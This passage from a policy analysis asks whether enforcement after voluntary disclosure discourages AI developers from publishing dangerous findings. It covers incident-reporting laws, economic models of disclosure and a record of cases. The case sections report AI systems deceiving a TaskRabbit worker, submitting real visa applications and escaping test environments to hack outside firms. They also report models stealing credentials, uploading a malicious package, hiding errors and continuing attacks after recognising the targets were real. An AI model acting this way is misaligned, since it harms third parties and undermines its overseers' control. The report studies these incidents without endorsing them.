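# Does enforcement after voluntary disclosure discourage AI developers from publishing dangerous capability findings?

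## What AI developers disclose and what enforcement can follow

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish a good deal about the dangers of their own products, including what a new model can do, how it performed in safety tests and, increasingly, what it did when it escaped their control. The law requires some of these disclosures, and the rest are voluntary. Regulators, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs read the same documents, and what they find can prompt or support enforcement after disclosure, meaning an investigation, order, penalty or lawsuit. The worry is that developers who fear these legal consequences will test less, write less down or publish less, which is known as a chilling effect.

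*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a small incident in 2026 that Anthropic itself reported to the US government. Anthropic had given a model the task of filling in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy would not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's public website and submitted 20 unfinished visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Without Anthropic's report, it is far from clear that anyone would have traced the applications to a language model. Hoefer also notes that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, which helps a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident.

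### The documents

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model and that describes the model's capabilities, safety tests and known failures. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, describes a test in which the model got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment.

Red-team reports are narrower, recording what happened when people or other AI systems attacked a model to find its weak points. Anthropic published one in 2022 together with a dataset of 38,961 such attacks. Developers now often include this material in the system card.

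A dangerous capability finding is a test result showing that a model could help cause serious harm, such as in cyberattacks or biology, even if no harm has occurred. In practice, these findings tend to be tentative. For example, Anthropic added stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because its tests could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

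An incident report describes something a model did that caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. Examples from Anthropic include the visa filings and a false tip that a model under test sent to the Philadelphia police.

A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Which events qualify depends on how "incident" is defined. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, mentions agents that attempted to insert malicious code into an open-source project. A failed attempt of that sort is a near miss if an incident requires harm, but it is already an incident if crossing a limit is enough.

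### Could, did, and broke a rule

Enforcement treats a capability finding, an incident and a broken rule differently, even when all of them sit in the same PDF.

A capability finding is evidence of what a model could do. None of the reporting laws described below penalises a company merely for having a model that scored high on a hacking test. The finding becomes legally important later, if harm follows and somebody wants to prove that the company foresaw it. An incident involves something the model actually did, so there may be a victim, a deadline for telling the authorities, and a claim for damages. A company can also break a rule without harming anyone. California, for instance, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that admits to skipping a test it promised in its framework has admitted a violation.

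Outsiders can also allege a violation by comparing what a company promised to publish with what it published. Forlini (2026) reported one such allegation, made in September 2026 by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. It did not claim that a model had hurt anyone.

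Disclosing an incident can also reveal how long the developer took to detect and report it. Anthropic's model sent the Philadelphia tip in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police then criticised the delay of roughly two months. That timeline is the part of the disclosure most useful for improving monitoring.

### Where a chilling effect could occur

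A developer makes several choices before the public reads anything, and fear of legal consequences could act on each of them.

1. **Whether to test.** A company that never measures whether its model can help make a pathogen has no finding to disclose. A chilling effect here is the hardest to observe, since nothing exists to compare against.
2. **What to write down.** Staff can record a result in full, with the names of those who saw it, or mention it in a meeting and move on.
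3. **Whom to tell.** The candidates are an outside evaluator, a regulator and the public. Slides from NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a workshop run by the US standards agency, separate a formal notification to a designated government body from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A company might cut back on one and keep up the other.
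4. **In how much detail, and when.** A system card can give the test, the score and the failures, or a sentence saying that the developer assessed the risk and found it acceptable.

Timing has been the biggest problem in practice. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two late disclosures. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to say publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Neither case proves that fear of enforcement caused the delay. OpenAI's apology said that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation, so it may have been waiting to confirm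 the facts as much as worrying about legal consequences. Developers may also disclose little for other legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or avoiding helping attackers.

### What the law already compels

In late 2026, the law required little disclosure of dangerous capability findings, which left much of it voluntary. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US legal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Existing duties come from three states and the European Union.

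| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What must be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts at the beginning of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |

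The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report, so part of the system card has been compulsory since the law took effect in January 2026. The law requires only summaries, and developers are "encouraged, but not required" to provide better disclosures. They may redact for reasons such as trade secrecy, cybersecurity and public safety, provided they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. Large developers must also send the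 state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.

The incident duty falls on all frontier developers, but it is narrow. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
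- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

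Only the last can occur without harm, and it has an exception for tests, so a capability finding from a deliberate evaluation will almost never trigger the deadline.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies after weighing risks such as those to trade secrets and security. The act contains no use restriction, which would bar authorities from using a report against the company that filed it but let them use the same facts if they learned them another way. The act also doesn't limit remedies under other laws.

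Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and run up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer can be penalized for failing to report an incident, failing to publish required documents, publishing false ones, or ignoring its own framework, but not for the incident itself. Taken alone, then, SB 53 mostly punishes failure to disclose, and a company afraid to report has more to fear from other laws.

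**New York and Illinois.** The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it lacked specificity, and the amended version, which she signed in March 2026 after a long negotiation, closely follows California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her office put the new maximum penalties at $1 million and $3 million. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write rules. The Attorney General enforces the act, and IRMI notes that private parties have no right to sue under it. Illinois's SB 315 has the same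 72-hour reporting window and nearly the same definition of an incident. Both laws start in 2027, so nothing developers did under a reporting duty in 2026 can be attributed to either.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models. These incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Developers can show how they comply by signing the act's voluntary Code of Practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have. Under the code, a first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure,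 five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. Officials must protect trade secrets in the information they receive, but they may use that information to enforce the act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so they can be far larger than California's. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

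### The Hugging Face gap

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California officials, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising given the law's text, because nobody reported a death or an injury, and an AI that breaks into another company's servers is not, on its face, deceiving its own developer.

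OpenAI notified the EU of the breach, but whether it had to is disputed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, treat the breach as reportable but doubt that future breaches will be. Fischer and Presta think the act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes the breach, and note that the Commission's guidance counting cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents is not binding. The best-known AI disclosure of the year therefore cannot be clearly classified as voluntary or compulsory. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

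OpenAI handled another security incident, known as RubyGems, differently. According to *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company, but that OpenAI had filed no formal report. The reporting duty is vague enough that OpenAI may have judged that RubyGems did not need to be reported, so the lack of a report doesn't necessarily mean the company had become wary of disclosure. OpenAI has also pushed for more legal compulsion, asking California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

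By the end of November, no breakout had clearly met the states' definition. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and the developers themselves. Very little of this information came from mandatory reporting, so discouraging voluntary disclosure would matter a great deal.

### The federal practices of October 2026

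The federal government has tried to fill the gap with guidance. In October 2026 the agencies responsible for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The document sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting. The last three practices cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. It also recommends that developers set severity scores for incidents and near misses and bring in independent auditors. Hoefer adds that it calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and after-action reports, which would leave a much fuller record than SB 53's "short and plain statement".

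Its definitions are broader than anything in state law. A *control incident* occurs when an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" breach the rules or safeguards that its operator set up to define the task or keep humans in charge, even if nobody outside the company is affected. "Uninstructed" excludes actions directed by the operator or an attacker, so a model that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page has not caused a control incident. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. An unauthorised bank transfer by an agent could therefore qualify as a control incident even if no hacking was involved.

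A *control near-miss* is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The visa applications, which did no apparent damage, look like a full control incident under these definitions but would not count as an incident of any kind under SB 53.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up that autumn, went further and said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents. No federal statute clearly supports that requirement, and voluntary guidance cannot prevent a state attorney general or a court from acting on a developer's report.

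### What enforcement can follow

A disclosure can lead to several kinds of action, most of them under laws that predate frontier AI:

- **Reporting and safety laws.** California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, and the EU's AI Office can demand information, investigate and fine.
- **Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, such as claims about safeguards that prove inaccurate.
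- **Securities law.** Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.
- **Data-breach law.** All 50 US states require notice when certain personal information leaks. Most of the reported breakouts exposed none.
- **Criminal law.** Merken and Scarcella suggest that the Justice Department could argue that a developer knowingly or recklessly let a crime happen. The main federal hacking statute requires intentional access, which is hard to show when an agent acted unprompted.
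- **Private lawsuits.** People or firms that suffered harm can sue under ordinary liability law, even where an AI statute gives them no claim of its own.

Several forms of enforcement depend on what the developer knew or said, which a system card or incident report puts in writing. Staying silent doesn't reliably protect a developer, because the FTC could also use its authority against a company suspected of concealing weaknesses it knew about.

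## How a developer weighs disclosure against silence

A developer with a worrying test result or incident log runs some legal risk whether it speaks or stays silent. A simple model can compare the two. It uses one probability and five amounts, here in millions of dollars:

- **p** is the detection probability, the chance that others would learn of the finding if the developer kept silent.
- **S** is the sanction if they do, including any damages.
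- **K** is an extra penalty for concealment.
- **s** is the sanction that authorities impose if the developer discloses.
- **B** is the benefit of disclosing, such as credibility with regulators or outside help with a fix.
- **C** is the follow-on cost of disclosing, such as private lawsuits.

Silence costs p(S + K) on average. Disclosure costs s + C and brings in B. A developer that cares only about money therefore discloses when

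B + p(S + K) > s + C

Disclosure pays only if the sanction that follows it, s, is below B − C + p(S + K). Suppose that, in millions of dollars, S is 100, K is zero, B is 5 and C is 3, and that p is 0.2. Silence then costs $20 million on average, and the benefit of disclosing exceeds the follow-on cost by $2 million, so disclosure pays as long as s is below $22 million. These figures are invented to show how the limit depends on the other terms.

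| Case | p | K | C | Disclosure pays if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 22 |
| Harder to detect | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Concealment penalised | 0.2 | 100 | 3 | 42 |
| Harder to detect, concealment penalised | 0.05 | 100 | 3 | 12 |
| Heavy private lawsuits | 0.2 | 0 | 30 | No level; even s = 0 is too high |

In the last case the developer would keep quiet even if a regulator promised complete immunity, because lawsuits would cost it 30 and speaking would gain it only 25. Regulators control s but usually have little influence over C. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested encouraging disclosure through safe harbours, which are rules that protect a party from specified liability if it meets stated conditions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to cyber insurance, where companies have concealed forensic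 findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

Existing law sets K at very different levels. California's maximum of $1 million for failing to report raises the limit in the starting case only from 22 to 22.2. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a developer with turnover of $10 billion. That K of 300 would bring the limit back to 22 even if p were only 0.05. But neither penalty applies to most capability findings, because developers have no duty to report them.

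### Why capability findings are easier to hide

Many incidents leave traces outside the developer's control. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, that company has its own logs and security staff, and a reason to complain publicly. Some incidents, like Anthropic's visa applications, are much harder to trace.

A dangerous capability finding may be only a score in an internal file about a model that nobody outside the company has used. It has no victim, and perhaps a few dozen employees know about it. An employee could still leak it, or an outside evaluator could run a similar test. Detection becomes more likely after release, when independent researchers can test the model themselves, so a developer may be able to hide a finding for months but not for years.

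A sanction for a capability finding normally depends on later harm, so p is the chance that harm occurs and someone then uncovers the old test result. If the chance of harm is 10% and the chance of discovery after harm is 50%, p is 0.05. With no penalty for concealment, an expected sanction of $7 million is then enough to keep the developer silent.

Developers sometimes disclose incidents that outsiders would have struggled to find. In early September 2026, OpenAI confirmed an incident involving a German wiki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). The EU code it had signed set no deadline for that kind of event. Eleven days after confirming the incident, the company disclosed six more and a new process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The six incidents involved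 unreleased models during training and evaluation, whose behaviour included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*).

Under the model, OpenAI must have expected a large benefit from candour or a small sanction, or thought that detection had become more likely now that people were looking. The disclosures are consistent with any of these explanations, and also with some people at the company thinking the public ought to know, a motive the model can only count as part of B.

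### Discounts for owning up

A regulator can encourage disclosure by reducing penalties for those who report themselves. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) answered the objection that this lets wrongdoers off lightly. They added self-reporting to a model in which authorities catch only some of the people who cause harm.

If 100 firms each commit a violation that carries a $100 million sanction and a one-in-five chance of detection, each firm faces an expected sanction of $20 million. If the regulator charges $19.9 million to any firm that reports itself, all 100 report, because reporting is slightly cheaper than risking detection. A firm deciding whether to commit the violation now expects to pay $19.9 million instead of $20 million, so the discount barely weakens deterrence.

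Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains from self-reporting. The authority doesn't have to spend effort detecting firms that report, and those firms face a known charge instead of an uncertain penalty, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk. The authority must still be able to catch firms that stay silent. If it dismissed its investigators because everybody was reporting, the probability of detection, p, would fall, and firms facing the same $19.9 million charge would stop reporting.

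Private lawsuits reduce the penalty a regulator can charge a firm that reports. If reporting also exposes the firm to $3 million in follow-on costs, and brings no other benefit, the regulator has to charge less than $17 million to get a report. With a penalty just under that limit, the firm still pays nearly $20 million in total, so deterrence holds. A regulator that ignores the follow-on costs and charges $19.9 million gets no reports.

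This argument suits incidents and broken rules better than capability findings, because it depends on there being a harmful act to deter. Discovering that a model can help with a cyberattack is not such an act, and penalizing a developer for reporting the discovery would deter only the report, or the test that produced it. A developer may still deserve a penalty for releasing the model carelessly, but that penalty should be based on the release.

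Early reports are also worth rewarding because they allow harm to be repaired. In *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, Innes (1999) studied environmental violations that can be cleaned up afterwards, and pointed out that firms that don't report them pay for a costly clean-up only if the authorities catch them. If the chance of detection is one in five, four out of five hidden spills are never cleaned up. If each spill would do a further $10 million of damage and cost $2 million to clean up, the average loss per hidden spill is $6.4 million, or 80% of the $8 million that a clean-up would have saved.

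Much the same applies to an AI agent that has stolen passwords, since the owner can change them only after learning of the theft. With a capability finding, other people have to do much of the repair. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the software's maintainers have to patch them, and they need a warning before someone else gets a similar model.

### Does silence give the developer away?

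According to an older argument, discounts should hardly be necessary, because silence is itself incriminating. Grossman (1981) illustrated this in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* with a seller of boxes that could each hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie about how many apples a box contains but may decline to say. Buyers reason that a seller with even three apples in a box would have said "at least three", so an unlabelled box must be empty. If the label promises at least six, they assume exactly six. Knowing this, the seller states the true number. Economists call this unravelling.

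In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot misreport it. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom noted that the model also applies to a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator.

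In an AI version of the argument, five developers have tested their models for the same danger, with one result at each level from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous). Everyone knows that all five ran the test. If all stay silent, outsiders assume each model is average, a 3. The developers at 1 and 2 look worse than they are, so they publish. The average among the silent developers rises to 4, so the developer at 3 publishes. The average then rises to 4.5, so the developer at 4 publishes too, and everyone can infer that the last result is 5.

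The unravelling argument fails most easily at its assumption that everyone knows who ran the test. Milgrom stated that the result requires the buyer to be able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know", and did not explore the case where the buyer cannot. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) took up that case to explain why company managers hold back information that would move their share price. Unravelling stops partway in this set-up, which *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises as one where the sender may have no evidence and a sender who has some can pretend to have none.

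The same five levels show where disclosure stops. Suppose many developers are spread evenly over the levels and half of them have no test result, but outsiders cannot tell which half. The silent group now includes many developers with nothing to hide, whose untested models average level 3. In equilibrium, developers who know they are at level 1, 2 or 3 publish, and those who know they are at 4 or 5 stay silent. Outsiders put the average silent developer at about 3.4, so a developer at 3 gains by publishing, but one at 4 would look worse.

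If outsiders knew that 90% of developers had a result, they would estimate the silent group's average at about 4.3. The developer at 4 would then publish, and only those at 5 would withhold their results. Proof that a test took place is therefore somewhat useful even when the result stays private. The risk-assessment summaries that SB 53 requires provide some of this proof, but they can be too vague to distinguish a 3 from a 5. Developers also have some choice over whether to test at all.

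Legal costs can also stop unravelling, even when everybody knows who has a finding. Grossman assumed that disclosure cost practically nothing. Suppose instead that, for each of the first five developers, the legal consequences of publishing are as bad as looking three quarters of a level more dangerous. Publishing would improve the image of the developer at 4 by only half a level, from 4.5 to 4, so it stays silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that a cost prevents unravelling only if it is large enough to offset the benefits of disclosure. A modest fine might therefore change nothing, while a large one keeps the developers with the most alarming results from publishing.

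### When a danger is also an achievement

Buyers in Grossman's model all agree that more apples are better, but a dangerous capability is less clear-cut, because a model that can break into computers is also impressive. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and set up Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Investors may see an announcement that alarms a regulator as good news, so they have no particular reason to treat silence as a sign of danger.

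*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that has verified evidence of a danger and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders act, but it is also a sign that the developer has made technical progress, and a rival may respond by speeding up its own research. Developers with a valuable lead lose the most from this, so they withhold more often. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18% of the advanced developers with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28% of the others, and a rival accelerates after 61% of warnings.

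This loss belongs in the inequality's C term, and no regulator imposes it. A developer with complete legal immunity could still withhold a finding for commercial reasons, so it is hard to tell from silence alone whether enforcement has had a chilling effect.

Ding's model also gives a reason not to reward public disclosure too generously. In the same example, raising the developer's private return from reporting from 4 to 7 lifts the reporting rates to 33% and 50%, but the rival now accelerates after every warning. Overall, warnings then slightly increase the risk of an accident instead of slightly reducing it. If the original example also includes a confidential channel, which reaches fewer defenders but is hidden from rivals, the rate of acceleration after a public warning falls from 61% to about 8%. Ding chose these parameters for illustration, so the results show that the problem is possible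 but not how large it is in practice.

### One case, many readers

The analysis so far treats s as known, but a developer has to estimate it. The best evidence is what happened to the last company that disclosed a dangerous capability finding.

Suppose developers think there is a 90% chance that the authorities will treat a candid report leniently, with a sanction of 5, and a 10% chance that they will treat it harshly, with a sanction of 60. The expected s is 10.5, below the starting limit of 22. Then one company discloses and publicly receives a sanction of 60. If the others now put the chance of harsh treatment at 40%, their expected s rises to 27, above the limit, and they all stop disclosing.

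A single case strongly affects a developer's estimate of enforcement risk only when there are few others to learn from. If 10 of 100 past disclosures had led to harsh enforcement, one more harsh case would raise a simple estimate of that risk from 10% to about 11%. AI developers have no such history, and there are so few of them that their lawyers all study the same cases.

What developers learn from a penalty depends on what the authority appears to be punishing. A large penalty for a company that hid an incident raises the expected K, which makes disclosure more attractive, while the same penalty for a company that reported promptly raises the expected s. Real cases can be hard to classify. One developer might conclude from the AI Office's response to OpenAI's Hugging Face report that reports should be fuller, while another might conclude that reports lead to investigations.

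Regulators can also encourage candour by rewarding it in later dealings with a firm. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, modelled environmental enforcement and found that rewarding self-policing with more lenient future enforcement increased auditing, repair and disclosure. The promise of better treatment next time adds to B, provided the firm believes that the regulator will remember.

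One company's disclosure can also prompt others to disclose. Dye and Sridharan (1995) describe in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* how other banks followed when Citibank reported the level of default on its Third World loans, and how waste management firms followed a write-off by Chambers Development. One plausible reason is that outsiders learn from the first announcement what the other firms probably know too, so those firms find it harder to pass off silence as ignorance. Outsiders would draw the same inference about AI developers that run similar tests on similar models.

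A vague enforcement policy, by contrast, discourages disclosure. If a written policy sets the sanction after disclosure at 15, the developer in the starting case discloses. If the policy commits the authority only to "take cooperation into account", the developer's lawyers might estimate a four-in-five chance of 15 and a one-in-five chance of 80. The expected sanction is then 28, and the developer keeps quiet. Vagueness could raise the expected sanction much more than it could lower it, because a sanction cannot fall below zero but can rise far above 15.

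Uncertainty about sanctions makes silence riskier too, though by much less. If the same vagueness added 13 to the expected sanction for a developer that was found out, the limit would rise by only a fifth of that, from 22 to 24.6, because a silent developer has a one-in-five chance of being sanctioned. Uncertainty also removes one advantage that Kaplow and Shavell found in self-reporting, which is that it replaces the risk of a sanction with a known one. A published ceiling of 20 would make disclosure the better choice again, even though it is higher than the 15 that the lawyers thought most likely.

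## How AI developers' disclosures have led to government action

A developer's lawyers can study cases from 2023 to December 2026. The main US law behind them is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against most kinds of business, including AI developers.

### From safety document to legal case

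Under the FTC's test, a company deceives consumers if it says or leaves out something that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and that matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove intent to mislead. If a developer promises on its website to test its models in sealed environments, and later admits in a published incident report that a test machine had been online, an investigator can compare the two pages without a leak or a whistleblower. The agency would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is easier for a claim about children's safety than for a technical detail that only specialists read.

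Disclosing risks helps a developer accused of deception. If its system card warned that the model invents facts, the company can cite the warning as evidence that it did not hide the problem. Deception law therefore gives developers more reason to remove reassuring promises than alarming findings.

A practice can be unfair even if the company made no false statement. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In an unfairness case, a published warning can hurt the developer because it helps show that injury was likely and that the company knew this when it released the product.

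Before suing, the FTC usually gathers evidence with a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that can require documents, written answers or testimony. The agency can use one to get the drafts, emails and test logs behind a published report. If a system card names the tests a developer ran, the agency knows which records to request.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Instead, it typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and the company faces heavy penalties if it breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. An AI developer facing an FTC case would therefore at first deal mostly with legal fees, demands on management time and long supervision.

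States have their own consumer-protection laws, many modelled on Section 5. State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation (up to $2,500 per violation under California's unfair competition law), and many states also let consumers sue.

In a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Courts commonly admit a company's own safety policies as evidence of what reasonable care required, although the policies usually aren't conclusive. A developer that promises more testing than its competitors and then skips some of it may be worse off in court than one that promised little. The hearsay rule doesn't exclude a party's own statements when an opponent uses them.

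### The record in brief

| Date | What the developer disclosed | Who acted | Did disclosure cause the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 system card and a ChatGPT data leak | Italy's privacy authority, FTC | In part; both had wider concerns |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | EU AI Office | Yes, but the complaint was that OpenAI disclosed too little |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's visa applications and false police tip | Super Intelligence Force | Yes, the same day |
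| October 2026 | Several incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic | FTC | Not the opening of the probe; probably some of its scope |
| October 2026 | No particular disclosure | State attorneys general | Apparently not |
| Late 2026 | Weaknesses in widely used cryptography | NSA | Yes, but as a request and not a sanction |

### 2023: OpenAI's own list of risks

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on 20 March 2023 because a bug had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The company then disclosed that the bug might also have exposed some subscribers' payment details. On 30 March, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The authority mentioned the leak in its order, but its main objections were that OpenAI lacked a legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. The authority lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI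 made changes.

The FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand that July. According to a summary by the law firm FKKS, the agency was investigating whether the company had put "personal reputations and data at risk", and it paid close attention to advertising and marketing. It asked for every public statement about the capabilities and accuracy of OpenAI's products, every disclosure about their limitations or risks, and any research on what consumers understood about them.

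Two of the FTC's requests drew directly on information OpenAI had volunteered. One concerned the March leak, which the summary describes as "self-reported". The other concerned the GPT-4 system card, which listed "safety challenges" such as false statements, privacy and cybersecurity. The FTC asked to what extent OpenAI had received complaints about specific instances of its models causing any of those harms.

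The system card shaped the FTC's questions but probably did not cause this investigation. False statements about real people were already a public problem, and the FTC could have found them by using the product. By naming a category of harm, however, OpenAI had given the agency a reason to ask for its complaint records in that category, and a lawyer reviewing the next card might prefer to list fewer harms. No penalty appears to have resulted from the demand.

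### July 2026: one disclosure prompts another

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, in which its models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The AI Office's investigation counts as enforcement after disclosure, but the company's alleged fault was disclosing too little.

OpenAI's announcement also led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its old test runs, which *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems during a hacking exercise. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because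 of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

The damage was modest but real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and other credentials from a company that shared its name with a fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. It kept going after it recognised that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, from which the model stole credentials.
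- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Detection was therefore fairly unlikely, and Anthropic could perhaps have kept quiet for months. Instead it praised OpenAI for publishing and urged other developers to run similar reviews. This is the best evidence from 2026 that one company's disclosure can encourage another's, at least before either had seen much of the government's response.

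The report also contains the kind of detail that worries defence lawyers. Anthropic listed precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before testing and monitoring the logs in real time. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Engineers call this a blameless postmortem, in which people describe a failure without defending themselves so that others can fix it. A plaintiff claiming negligence would have to establish much the same list of missed precautions, which without the report would take months of document requests and expert witnesses.

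Anthropic's account became less favourable to the company as it learned more. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. In a September follow-up, Anthropic called the models' actions "misaligned", though narrow in scope. In one experiment, researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Mythos 5 still attacked. Good science requires such corrections, but an opponent in court could present the July version as an attempt to play the problem down. A company that waits until its investigation is complete avoids contradicting itself but tells its victims later.

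Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) treated the two disclosures as a pattern that raised new questions about how developers secure their tests. Developers that had published nothing about their own test environments avoided that coverage.

### October 2026: "not optional"

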